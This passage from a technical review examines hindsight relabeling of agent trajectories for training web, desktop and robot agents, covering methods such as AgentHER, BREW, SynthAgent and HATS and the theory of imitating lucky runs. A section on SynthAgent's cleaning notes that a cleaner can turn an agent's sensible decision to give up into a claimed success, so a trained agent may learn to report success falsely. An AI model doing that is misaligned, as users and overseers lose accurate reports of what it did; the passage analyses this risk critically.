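Without masking, relabeling barely helped the weakest agent. It raised success in new rooms from 55.2% to 58.2% and made no difference in familiar rooms. Li and colleagues attribute this to pointless back-and-forth, such as repeated visits to the same cupboard, which is bad behavior for an agent to imitate.

However, opening a cupboard and finding it empty is also how an agent searches. A labeler that reads the finished record knows where the object was, so it can easily mistake a reasonable look in the wrong place for a wasted step. Li and colleagues gave it different instructions for each benchmark:

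- For ALFWorld, the prompt warns that some goals need early exploration to find the objects, but it counts visits to unrelated locations as irrelevant.
- For PlanCraft, an action that clears a misplaced item out of the way is necessary, while the mistake itself is not. The agent practices the correction without practicing the error.
- For WebShop, an action counts if it changed what the agent seemed to be shopping for, or if removing it would break the path to the purchase. "Dead ends later abandoned" don't count.

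The WebShop test penalizes search the most. Suppose an agent opens a product page, sees that the shoes don't come in the right size, goes back and buys another pair. The agent could have made the same purchase without the first visit. The visit changed only what the agent knew, so a test of what the outcome depended on will tend to mark it as irrelevant.

Masked actions stay in the history, so the agent still learns part of how to search. In the Soft Wrap run, it no longer learns to open File or Edit, but it learns to open View after File and Edit have turned up nothing. Some builders cut the two visits from the record, which loses this lesson. But masking doesn't give the agent practice at making a first guess that might be wrong. Across many runs, the first clicks left to train on are mostly those that happened to be right, so masking pushes the agent towards recalling the right first move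 instead of searching for it.

The step that backs out of a mistake, such as "close the Edit menu", is a borderline case. If the labeler marks it as necessary, the agent learns to leave a dead end. If the labeler treats the whole detour as one mistake, the step still appears in the history the agent sees, but the agent is never trained to take it.

The ALFWorld results suggest that an agent trained with masking can still search. In a new room the agent can't know which cupboard holds the mug, yet HSL with masking solved nearly all of these tasks. But the agent may have learned to search from the ordinary demonstrations, which weren't masked, and the ALFWorld prompt protected at least some exploration from masking. Li and colleagues don't report a version that masks repeated visits but keeps first looks in the wrong place, which would separate wasted steps from search.

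### Relabeling a stock of failures

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, leaves the actions alone and relabels failed runs after collecting them. A weak agent, GPT-3.5-turbo, supplied 3,000 failures from WebArena and 5,000 from ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call online services. Each run goes through four stages:

1. A detector sorts the failure into one of six types, such as an incomplete task or a violated constraint, and discards runs with serious errors or nothing to recover.
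2. An extractor summarizes what the agent actually found or did, using only facts that appear in the observations.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction that the run fulfils and rates its own confidence. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then judges whether the run really fulfils it. If either is unconvinced, GPT-4o-mini can try again, up to three attempts in total.
4. The accepted pair becomes training data for SFT and DPO, where the DPO data also treat the run as a poor match for its original instruction.

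In one example, the agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had a vegan menu and was open late on Sundays, but there was none. The new instruction was to find the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, which the agent had done.

Ding trained four models and compared them with versions trained only on successful runs. The relabeled data added 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench. Results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, show where the WebArena gain came from:

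| Training data | WebArena test tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2 |
| Failed runs with their original instructions | 13.9 |
| Successful runs only | 17.8 |
| AgentHER with random instructions | 20.4 |
| AgentHER with one judge | 25.7 |
| AgentHER with two judges | 26.5 |

Training on failures improves on the untrained model even when they keep their original, unfulfilled instructions. Training with random instructions beats training on successes alone, which is similar to BAGEL's result with shuffled demonstrations. But the correct instruction adds much more here, about 6 points, or around 12 of the 200 test tasks. The second judge's 0.8 points amount to fewer than two tasks.

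The test tasks were new, but they used the same sites as the training runs, so recall could account for part of the gain. Ding also tested the model trained with relabeled WebArena runs on ToolBench, where knowing the layout of a shop or forum doesn't help. It solved 66.6% of the tasks, compared with 57.1% for the model trained on WebArena successes and 61.2% for a model trained on ToolBench's own successes. So the relabeled runs taught something more general than site layouts, though this could be how to format a call or when to stop, rather than search.

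### How clean are the labels?

Ding reports that label noise on WebArena, the share of accepted instructions that the run doesn't fulfil, fell from 5.9% with one judge to 2.9% with two. These figures come from a human check of 200 relabeled runs. One judge accepted 169 of them, about 10 wrongly, and two judges accepted 137, about 4 wrongly. The reported precision of 97.1% is equivalent to the 2.9% noise rate, and precision on 132 ToolBench pairs was 96.0%. If the 137 are a subset of the 169, as seems likely, the second judge removed about six bad labels and about 26 good ones. A second judge plausibly reduces noise, but with so few errors the size of the improvement is uncertain.

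The paper is inconsistent about what caused the drop in noise. One passage attributes all of it to discarding runs with serious errors. But the component comparison points to the second judge, since removing that judge alone raises the noise back to 5.9%. The pipeline also has a fallback that accepts some instructions based only on GPT-4o-mini's confidence, at a lower threshold, so not every accepted pair has passed both judges.

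Three doctoral students rated the pairs without seeing the original instruction or the judges' scores, and they agreed well with one another. But each spent only about three hours on 200 pairs, or less than a minute per run. They judged whether the run was "a correct and complete demonstration" of the new instruction, but not whether the agent had any reason to take its steps.

In one published example, both judges accepted a new instruction that the agent's run didn't satisfy. The agent was originally asked to find a user's open issues on a code-hosting site and list those that hadn't been updated for 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered for recent updates, got 8, and reported that none were stale, overlooking the other three. The new instruction was to list *all* the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. The judges accepted it because the full list had appeared on the screen,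 but the agent's answer mentions only 8 issues and gives no labels. A student trained on this run learns to apply a filter the user didn't ask for and to answer a different question. Masking might have removed the filter, but the answer would still be wrong.

### Running the new task

A stricter check is to test whether an agent can carry out the new instruction. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) does this with failed runs. A model writes a task that the failed behavior would have solved, and the agent attempts it from the beginning. This turned about half of the failures into successes. In the other half, the agent presumably failed at something it had supposedly just done, which suggests either a bad label or a lucky run. Relabeling without this check would have kept some of those runs as demonstrations.

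BREW leaves the agent's weights unchanged and gives it short documents to look up during later tasks. One model reads the runs and extracts lessons, and another organizes them into these documents. The same behavior yields a different lesson depending on its label, because failed runs produce advice on what went wrong and successful runs produce advice on what to do. A search procedure then tries different versions of the documents and keeps those that help most.

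BREW is designed for recall, and people can read and correct what it stores. A typical entry might record that the option to export a document to PDF is in the File menu. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, BREW raised one agent's success rate from 53.3% to 61.7%. The largest gains were in programs such as Writer and Thunderbird, where much of the work is repeated menu navigation. There was almost no gain in the image editor GIMP, where the difficulty is moving the mouse precisely.

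Kirtania and colleagues report that relabeling helped on all three benchmarks. They also found that a rival memory system that stored runs almost word for word lowered the OSWorld score to 43.8%, because it retrieved action sequences that no longer fit when the goal or starting screen had changed.

### Relabeling during reinforcement learning

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, return to robot arms, where relabeling began, but use a model that follows instructions in ordinary language. They start from GRPO, a method in which the robot attempts the same instruction several times and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. GRPO therefore has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails.

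In that case, a model that can interpret video watches one failed attempt and writes an instruction for what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot touched nothing. The model then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, giving half a point when it is unsure. The robot also keeps training on the original instruction.

In simulation, this method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. A real robot that had to put a green container in a bowl went from 0% to 56% success within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. The robot had often grabbed a roll of tape regardless of the instruction, so it could find objects but had trouble connecting words to them.

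The new instructions had to match the behavior in the runs they were paired with. After training with relabeled runs, the simulated robot closed a microwave door 94% of the time, but this fell to 0% when Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among the runs. They also tried a version that imitates relabeled runs, adapted from earlier work on language models. On one set of simulated tasks, it reached 1.5% success after 20 training steps, compared with 22.8% for plain GRPO and 29.1% for their own method.

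## What does a model learn, in theory, from relabeled trajectories?

A student that imitates relabeled runs learns how often each action appears in runs with a given label. Bayes' rule splits that frequency into parts that are easier to understand.

### The formula for a relabeled click

Let $h$ be the history, meaning everything the explorer has seen and done so far. Let $a$ be its next action, $\pi(a \mid h)$ the probability that it takes this action, and $g$ the instruction that the labeler later writes for the finished run. A student with enough data and a perfect fit takes action $a$ with probability

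$$P(a \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{P(g \mid h, a)}{P(g \mid h)}$$

The first factor doesn't contain $g$ because the explorer acted without it. The fraction measures how much the action raised the chance that the run would get this label. If opening View doubles the chance that a run is labeled "turn on Soft Wrap", a student given that instruction opens View twice as often as the explorer did.

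*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula for imitation of relabeled runs in general and identifies $P(g \mid h, a)$ as a Q-value, the reinforcement learning term for how well an agent can expect to do after taking an action. The student therefore keeps the explorer's habits and shifts them towards actions that tended to succeed, but it doesn't learn to pick the best action.

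The Q-value also hides an average. Let $\ell$ be the layout of the site, including the menus that nobody has opened yet, and let $L(g \mid \tau)$ be the chance that the labeler gives the finished run $\tau$ the instruction $g$ and the builder keeps the pair. Then

$$P(g \mid h, a) = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid h) \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid h, a, \ell)\, L(g \mid \tau)$$

The layout's probability depends on $h$ alone, since the explorer chose its action without any other information about the site. The student therefore learns an average over all the sites that look the same up to this point. If they all keep Soft Wrap under View, the average works as well as knowing the site, but if they differ, the student learns to guess in proportions set by that average.

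The factor $L$ reflects the labeler's habits. Suppose a labeler writes "turn on Soft Wrap" for short runs but "look through the menus" for long ones that end at the same item. The runs labeled "turn on Soft Wrap" are then mostly ones that reached the item by lucky clicks, even though every label is correct. Discarding long runs when building the dataset has the same effect.

### Three menus

This invented example allows exact answers. A setting is in menu A on 50% of sites, menu B on 30% and menu C on 20%, and the sites look identical until someone opens a menu. The explorer opens the menus in random order without repeats, closing each wrong one, and stops when it finds the setting. The setting is the only thing on the site worth labeling.

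Suppose the builder keeps only the runs that found the setting in the first menu. The explorer tried each menu equally often, so the kept runs contain clicks on A, B and C in the proportions 50, 30 and 20. The student copies these proportions and finds the setting at once with probability

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

This is better than the explorer's 33%, but always opening A would give 50%. In the other 62% of cases, the student opens a menu that doesn't contain the setting, and no training example shows what to do next.

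If the builder keeps whole runs, every run ends with the same label, whichever menu the explorer tried first. The fraction in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the student copies the explorer. The student searches at random and opens two menus on average.

Hindsight Supervised Learning masks the wrong clicks, which gives a third result. If the loss still includes the steps that close a wrong menu, the student learns to close it and choose among the remaining menus in proportion to their chances of being right. After a miss at A, for example, it chooses B 60% of the time and C 40%. It opens one menu with probability 0.380, two with probability 0.339 and three with probability 0.281, for an average of about 1.90 menus.

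| What the student imitates | First click on A, B, C (%) | Found at first click (%) | Menus opened on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hits only | 50, 30, 20 | 38 | no examples after a miss |
| Whole runs | 33, 33, 33 | 33 | 2.00 |
| Whole runs, wrong clicks masked | 50, 30, 20 | 38 | 1.90 |
| Best order (A, then B, then C) | 100, 0, 0 | 50 | 1.70 |

The average in the third row depends on the student remembering which menus it has tried. If the student sees only the current screen, a row of closed menus looks the same before and after a miss, so it may open the same wrong menu again. The average then rises from 1.90 to 3.

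The results in the table also depend on how the agent picks an action at test time. They are for an agent that samples from its learned probabilities. If the agent instead always takes the most probable action, the student in the third row opens A, B and C in the best order, and the student trained on direct hits always opens A first.

That shortcut works only because this explorer was equally likely to open each menu first. Suppose it instead opens C first 60% of the time, and A and B 20% each. Among its direct hits, 43% are then clicks on C, 36% on A and 21% on B. A student that samples from these succeeds on its first click 33% of the time, up from the explorer's 28%. A student that always takes the most probable click opens C, which is the most common direct hit only because the explorer opened it so often, and succeeds just 20% of the time.

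### Lucky outcomes

In the direct hits, every click on B reveals the setting, but on real sites only 30% of clicks on B do. A student trained on the kept runs can learn to make the same guess, though it will still fail 70% of the time on real sites.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyzes this problem for agents that learn by imitating runs with a chosen outcome. In its simplest example, an agent picks one of three actions. The first always earns a reward of 1, the second sometimes earns 1 but averages −2.5, and the third never earns 1. If the data come from random choices, a third of the runs that earned 1 used the second action, so an agent that imitates those runs picks that action a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the agent imitates only the runs that earned 1 and so never learns from the second action's losses.

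They also prove when this kind of imitation works. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student reaches a goal every time if and only if knowing the goal doesn't change the odds of what the environment does next:

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation. Direct hits break this condition because the chance that B reveals the setting is 30% on the left side and 100% on the right. Whole runs satisfy it, with 30% on both sides, and the student always finds the setting eventually. The theorem covers whether the student reaches the goal but not how long it takes, so it allows for random search.

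Whole runs on a real site won't meet the condition as neatly. A site has many settings, and an explorer that finds a different one first may stop there and get a different label. The runs labeled "turn on Soft Wrap" will then overrepresent runs that reached that setting early, even if the builder discards nothing.

Paster and colleagues tested the problem on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. An agent that imitated winning runs won about 60% of its games, and training on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them didn't raise its win rate. Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs by features that don't help predict the environment's random responses, then trains the agent on each group's average result instead of each run's own result. An agent trained this way won about 80% of its games.

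ESPER needs a model that predicts the environment fairly well, and it was tested only with numerical scores as goals. A similar approach for written instructions might be to prefer labels that the agent's actions guarantee. "Open the View menu" is achievable whenever a View menu is on the screen, while "turn on Soft Wrap" depends on what the menu contains. But most user requests are of the second kind.

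### The imitation gap

Researchers have studied a closely related problem in which the demonstrations come from an expert who knows more than the student. In Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, the imitation gap is the difference between what such a teacher does and what a student learns by copying it. They prove that the student learns the teacher's average behavior over all the situations that look the same to the student. For a teacher that knows the layout, this means

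$$P_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid h)\; P_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid h, \ell)$$

In the menu example, a teacher with full information about every site opens the right menu each time, and the student again learns to open A, B and C in the proportions 50, 30 and 20. The direct hits of an explorer with no information about the sites give the same data, so selecting lucky runs after the fact can produce exactly the demonstrations that a fully informed expert would have given.

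One of their examples shows how this undermines search. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. The sensible plan is to walk one way and turn back if the goal isn't there. A teacher that knows the goal's location walks straight to it, left half the time and right half the time. The student therefore steps left or right at random until one end comes into view. If the ends are 10 steps away and the agent sees 1 step ahead, reaching a point where it can see an end takes 81 steps on average, compared with 9 if it walks straight in either direction.

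Weihs and colleagues assume that the teacher can give advice at any position the agent might reach, but people who build web data usually have only the finished runs. In the teacher's runs, a step to the right is always followed by another step to the right, because the goal is there. A student that sees its past moves would learn to pick a side at random and keep going that way. It would have no example of turning back at the wrong end. A web agent that guesses the Tools menu could go wrong in the same way, clicking deeper into Tools because every training run that opened Tools found its target there.

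Weihs and colleagues also show that a student can miss a safe option. In a version with four doors, one opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. The code never changes, so an agent could learn it by trial and error. Of the other three doors, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the good one changes each time. A teacher that knows the good door always opens it, so the student never sees the code used. The student guesses among the three and averages −0.67, when it could have earned 1. The command search box in a text editor is a bit like the door with the code. It finds a setting wherever it is in the menus, but an expert who knows the menus may have no reason to use it.

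The gap also appears in *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026), where the teacher is a language model that has the answer to a problem and the student is one that doesn't. The teacher favors some words that make sense only if the answer is already known, and the mismatch between the two models grows towards the end of long responses.

### Runs that had another goal

If builders pool and relabel a trained agent's failed runs, the $\pi(a \mid h)$ in Bayes' rule becomes the agent's average behavior across all its tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore describe relabeled imitation as averaging the agent's behavior over tasks, then shifting that average towards what worked for the task at hand. The shift always helps, but the averaging can hurt performance by more than the shift improves it.

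To see how, suppose that in the menu example an agent already opens A whenever a user asks it to find our setting, and succeeds at once on 50% of sites. But 90% of its tasks ask for some other option, and for those it opens C. On 20% of sites, C also contains our setting, and the labeler lists everything the agent found. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 then get the label "find the setting" after a click on A, and 180 after a click on C. A model trained on these runs opens C 78% of the time when asked for the setting, and its success rate is 27%, compared with the original agent's 50%.

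Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with two tasks in which performance drops by 13%, and they prove that repeated rounds of relabeling and training can make an agent worse each time. The harm is greatest when tasks pass through the same screens but need different actions there. This is common on websites, where many tasks start from the same page. This harm may help explain why Hindsight Supervised Learning lowered a good agent's score when it used only relabeled failures.

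The proposed remedy is to train a second model to predict the agent's actions without the instruction. Dividing by this model's probabilities cancels the average, and multiplying by the agent's original probabilities for the task restores what it had already learned. In the example, the agent goes back to opening A.

On the tasks from *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019), this version improved on that paper's method, a widely used form of relabeling and imitation, by a median of only 3%. The median improvement rose to 149% when some actions were made much more common than others in the data, and to 62% when some goals were. So the averaging problem may be negligible in balanced data but severe in unbalanced data. Web data are more likely to be unbalanced, since explorers and users both visit some pages more often than others.

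Plain relabeled imitation also ignores some of the information in a failed run, because the student learns what the actions achieved but not that they failed to achieve the original goal (*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, 2025).

### Relabeling as inverse reinforcement learning

So far the labels have been given, and the question was what the student makes of them. A labeler can also choose among several correct labels, and there is a theory of which to choose. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and infers the goal that would best explain it. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, show that the best way to relabel a run, in a standard version of reinforcement learning that rewards both success and variety, is to make this inference:

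$$q(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\,\exp\big(R_g(\tau) - \log Z(g)\big)$$

Here $p(g)$ is how common task $g$ is, $R_g(\tau)$ is the reward run $\tau$ would earn on it, and $Z(g)$ measures how easy it is to earn reward on that task. If each run counts as a success only for the goal of reaching the state where it ended, the formula reduces to the goal swap in "Hindsight Experience Replay".

The correction for easy tasks is the useful part of the formula for written instructions, because it favors labels that only a few runs would fit. Without it, a labeler that picks the task with the highest reward would give almost every run the easiest label. Suppose a run that turns on Soft Wrap also fulfils "open a menu", both tasks are equally common, and random clicking opens a menu ten times as often as it turns on Soft Wrap. If the reward depends only on success, the formula makes "turn on Soft Wrap" ten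 times as likely as "open a menu" to be the label.

*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) uses a simpler rule with a similar purpose. It compares a new run with earlier ones on a sample of tasks and relabels the run with the task on which it ranks highest. Completing a task isn't enough to earn its label, since a run with five wasted clicks could rank low on "turn on Soft Wrap" even though it succeeded.

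The 2020 paper proves that the inferred labels bring the data closer to ideal behavior than the original labels do, unless the agent already behaves ideally. But the formula credits a run with the reward it actually earned, so it doesn't remove luck, and a blind click on View gets full credit if Soft Wrap was there. Eysenbach and colleagues also give a version for single actions that uses expected future reward, which averages over luck. The methods in both papers can pass the relabeled runs to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which, unlike SFT, estimates the value of each action.

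### When imitation is sound

There is a good reply to the case against relabeled imitation. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that an agent exactly imitating a policy's successful runs succeeds at least as often as that policy. Eysenbach and colleagues prove the same for relabeled runs from an explorer without a goal. The student may copy the explorer's lucky guesses, but good guesses lead to success more often than bad ones.

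Russo also shows that the relative improvement from imitating success is at least the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates, a measure of how much they differ between the actions the explorer might take. For the three menus this is 0.14, which is exactly the relative gain from 33% to 38%. In his account, imitating success fails by changing behavior too little. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to just 50.005%.

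Repeating the process can close the rest of the gap. The new agent tries the same task, the builder keeps its successes, and training starts again. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that under fairly general conditions this converges to the best policy available. By the paper's formula, the first-click success rate in the menu example rises from 33% to 38%, 42% and 45%, and approaches 50%. The final policy is the best among those limited to actions the original explorer sometimes took. If the explorer never used the command search box, repetition will not introduce it.

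These guarantees are real but have conditions that web data often don't meet:

- The comparison is with the explorer. A pretrained model that receives the instruction "turn on Soft Wrap" may already choose better than an explorer with no instruction, and training on the explorer's clicks could make it worse.
- The student must act with the learned probabilities. As the explorer with a preference for C showed, always taking the most probable action can do worse than the explorer.
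- Success in the data must mean the same thing as success at test time. Russo finds that a stricter standard can speed up learning at first, but one that is too strict favors risky actions. A builder who keeps only the shortest runs may keep correct guesses and discard every use of the search box.

Another reply is that most websites are deterministic, so a click on View opens the same menu every time. Relabeling is safer when actions have fixed results, and *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) avoids hindsight bias altogether by working only in deterministic environments. But the argument holds only if the agent knows which state it is in. An agent that can't see inside a menu faces uncertain results even if the program has no randomness, and Paster and colleagues explicitly count hidden information as a source of chance.

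Even a little randomness can matter over a long task. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) bounds how far an imitating agent can fall short of its target score. The bound includes a term $\epsilon H^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step goes differently than expected and $H$ is the number of steps. With a 1% chance and 20 steps, this term allows a worst-case shortfall of 4 points out of a possible 20, though the shortfall will be smaller on many tasks.

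The strongest reply is that most steps in a web task aren't guesses. If the user wants a list of contributors and the page has a link called "Contributors", the right click follows from the instruction and the screen. An explorer that clicked the link for no reason has still produced a correct example. Relabeled examples are also useful if the agent will work on the same sites it trained on, where the layout stays the same and recall is reliable.

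For steps where the agent does have to guess, the history can supply information missing from the screen. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) considers an expert with information that the student can't observe directly. If the student can infer all of it from the history, the gap between them approaches zero as training error approaches zero, though in the worst case the gap grows with the square of the run's length. After opening A and B without success, an agent on our three-menu site knows as much as any expert, because only C is left. It can use that knowledge if its training runs include failed attempts and its input includes what it has already tried.

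## Does the written instruction fit what the agent did?

In the menu example, every label was correct. Real labelers make mistakes, and even an accurate instruction can be a poor one to train on. An instruction can fail to fit its run in four ways:

- It claims something that didn't happen. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, give their labeler a worked example from a game like Minecraft. The agent chops a tree, places a crafting table, makes a wooden pickaxe and sleeps. The model answer lists "prepare all tools to collect stone, then make stone pickaxe" as completed, though the agent never touched any stone.
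- The early steps have nothing to do with it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) show a case in *Adapting Web Agents with Synthetic Supervision*, the paper on SynthAgent. An agent was looking for the cheapest vitamin supplement when a page didn't open as expected, and a model changed the task to finding the cheapest product in "Health & Household". Whatever the agent had done about vitamins now belongs to a task that doesn't mention them.
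- It spells out the route. In *HATS*, an instruction to delete two audio recordings grows over three rounds until it tells the agent which icons to tap, when to scroll and where to find the trash bin.
- It names things that only exploration could reveal. Pahuja and colleagues describe a run that began as "Find today's deals on Amazon" and ended as an instruction to check out one particular Wi-Fi router "with 36% off".

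A student trained on false claims may learn to stop before the task is done, and one trained on irrelevant early steps may learn to wander. Routes and insider details are harder to catch, because a judge who checks only whether the run fulfils the instruction will accept them. But they remove the student's need to search. For example, "switch on the wrapping option in the View menu" already gives the option's location. The noise rate that Ding reports for AgentHER covers only false claims.

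Insider details are also a matter of degree. A user might have seen the router in an advertisement, and someone who asks to delete "Record-10" presumably knows their own recordings. A detail is a problem if most users wouldn't know it and it helps the agent find the place.

### Changing the task during the run

OS-Genesis proposes a task after seeing the result of a single click. Wang and colleagues object that such tasks often mention options or account states that don't exist, and their own data partly supports this. Their system, SynthAgent, also proposes tasks from single clicks, using a prompt largely taken from OS-Genesis, but then corrects them while the agent works. GPT-4.1 judged that only 47.4% of the runs without those corrections completed their task. Some of the others probably failed because of the agent and not the task.

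Pahuja and colleagues settle on a task later. In their Explorer pipeline, GPT-4o looks at a homepage, writes a vague task and takes a first action. At each later step it chooses the next action and rewrites the task to fit everything done so far. At the end, a summarizer writes the final instruction from all the actions and screenshots, and a verifier judges whether the run fulfils it. About 94,000 of 175,000 runs passed, at a cost of 28 cents each.

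The summarizer is prompted to describe what the user wants and leave out how to do it, which helps keep the agent's steps out of the instruction. But it is also prompted to include budgets, product features and other specifications that narrow the search to a particular item, which can let in details the user wouldn't know before the search. One published instruction is for a three-seat fabric sofa and includes the model name.

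Pahuja and colleagues trained two small models on about 30,000 of these runs. On 83 human-written tasks on live websites, Phi-3.5V rose from 2.4% to 18.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B from 14.5% to 19.3%, a gain of only four tasks. These scores are the best of three test runs. On MiniWoB++, the same models gained 11 and 16 percentage points without training on its pages.

Wang and colleagues argue that constantly rewriting the task makes the agent wander, so its early steps serve versions of the task that were later replaced. When they rebuilt Explorer with GPT-4.1, the task changed 8.6 times per run, and 68.3% of runs hit the 30-step limit. Student models trained on this data did worse than untrained ones.

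Explorer's summarizer must write a final instruction that accounts for the whole run, and its verifier rejects runs without a clear purpose, such as those that browse one product after another with no sign of wanting to buy. This deals with the worst cases, but the verifier checks whether the agent completed the task, and an agent can do that after five irrelevant clicks. When Pahuja and colleagues examined 20 failures of their trained agent, the most common error was doing things unrelated to the task. Training on runs with irrelevant beginnings would likely produce this error, though 20 cases are few, and small models also drift for other reasons.

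The rebuilt version may not be a fair test of the original. Its runs averaged 20.5 steps, while the runs Pahuja and colleagues kept averaged 7.7. They also trained only on runs that passed the verifier. If the rebuilt dataset included the runs that hit the limit, its poor results are better evidence about unfinished runs than about misaligned ones.

A filter also removed some of the searching from Explorer's data. Before training, Pahuja and colleagues dropped every run with more than two scrolls, roughly a quarter of those they had selected, so that the student model wouldn't scroll too much. Scrolling is the simplest way to look for something on a page, so this filter favors runs in which the target was near the top.

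### Repairing the task, then the run

SynthAgent changes the task only when something seems wrong. The trigger is

$$\mathcal{C} = \neg\,\text{ExistsUI} \;\lor\; \text{MissingArgs} \;\lor\; \text{Stall}$$

The first term is true if the task refers to something that isn't there, the second if the task lacks a necessary detail such as a username, and the third if three actions in a row change nothing or the agent enters the same loop twice. A model then rewrites the task to match what the agent has seen, changing it as little as possible. Runs averaged two rewrites each.

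The model is prompted to rewrite the task as one that is already complete or very likely to be complete soon, so this is partly hindsight relabeling in the middle of a run. Rewriting can also remove examples of continued searching from the data, because one of the listed reasons for a rewrite is that the agent can't find the target. An agent that has opened two of three menus can't tell whether the setting is in the third or doesn't exist. If the model rewrites the task at that point, the data won't include an example of the agent opening the third menu.

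After the run ends, GPT-4.1 reads it together with the final task and cleans it. It can delete steps, reorder steps that don't depend on each other, discard the run or leave it unchanged. It left 58.6% of the runs unchanged, deleted steps from 39.3%, reordered 1.7% and discarded 0.4%. In the published example, an agent clicked a broken sorting option 19 times, and the cleaned run has 9 steps.

But this cleaning also uses hindsight, because the model that deletes steps has access to the run's outcome. Wang and colleagues explicitly count dead ends as noise to remove. In the menu example, deleting the steps that open wrong menus makes it look as if the agent went straight to the right one.

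Cleaning raised the share of runs that GPT-4.1 judged complete from 73.8% to 96.5%, even though it takes place offline and can't complete anything on the website. Discarding runs can't explain the rise, since only 11 of about 2,500 were discarded. Part of the explanation is that the prompt lets the model replace an agent's decision to give up with a successful ending and write the final answer itself. This is a reasonable correction if the agent had seen the answer but failed to report it. Otherwise, the cleaned run contains a false claim, and a student model trained on it may learn to report success where the original agent sensibly stopped.

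The quality scores have a related weakness. GPT-5.1 rated the runs 68.7 out of 100 without cleaning and 82.6 with it. The prompt that controls the cleaning also contains the scoring guidelines, which give a quarter of the points for avoiding "redundant or unnecessary actions". Removing detours therefore raises the score whether or not it helps the student.

### Does the cleaner data help?

The trained students provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to build all the datasets, with up to 500 runs for each of WebArena's five sites. They tested the students on 226 WebArena tasks and on 300 tasks from 136 live websites that had supplied no training data. The live-site figures below are averages over three automatic judges.

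| Training data | WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | WebArena, UI-TARS-1.5-7B (%) | Live sites, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| Instruction-first | 11.5 | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| OS-Genesis | 13.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Explorer, rebuilt | 4.4 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| SynthAgent | 20.8 | 17.3 | 23.6 |

SynthAgent beats OS-Genesis by 17 WebArena tasks with one model and by six with the other. The live-site result is more interesting because the student can't have memorized those layouts. The SynthAgent student's average there comes close to GPT-4.1's 24.6%, but the judges disagree about absolute scores, and their estimates for the student range from 15.7% to 31.7%.

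The ablations remove one part of the method at a time, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B on WebArena. One part is exploration, in which a model sorts the buttons, links and fields on each page by function, and SynthAgent tries up to two from each group instead of clicking at random.

| Version of SynthAgent | WebArena tasks solved (%) | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20.8 | 47 |
| Without sorting by function | 17.3 | 39 |
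| Without cleaning of runs | 16.8 | 38 |
| Without correction of tasks | 15.9 | 36 |
| Without cleaning or correction | 15.9 | 36 |

Cleaning alone adds nothing, correction alone adds two tasks, and together they add eleven. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that changing the task makes it feasible but leaves misaligned steps, which cleaning then removes. However, a score near 20% on 226 tasks has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

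These ablations also can't show how cleaning affects search, because the student trained on the same five sites and could rely on recall. Testing a version without cleaning on the live sites would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues ran the ablations only on WebArena.

### When the instruction becomes a set of directions

*HATS* repairs the instruction by testing it. A model picks a coherent stretch $A$ from an exploratory run and writes an instruction for it. An agent then follows the instruction from the same starting screen, which gives a second run $B$. The score is the share of steps in $A$ that the second run reproduces:

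$$R(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of steps in } A \text{ matched by a step in } B}{\text{number of steps in } A}$$

If the score is below 0.7, a model rewrites the instruction and the agent tries again. HATS discards pairs that never reach the threshold. BAGEL uses a similar loop, but it changes the label to fit the latest run, while HATS changes the instruction to make the agent repeat the first run.

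The method has the advantage of preserving the agent's searching. The dataset keeps $B$, the run of an agent that was trying to follow the instruction, and the score doesn't penalize extra steps. If $A$ is "open View, click Soft Wrap" and the agent opens File first, $B$ still scores 1, and the visit to File stays in the data.

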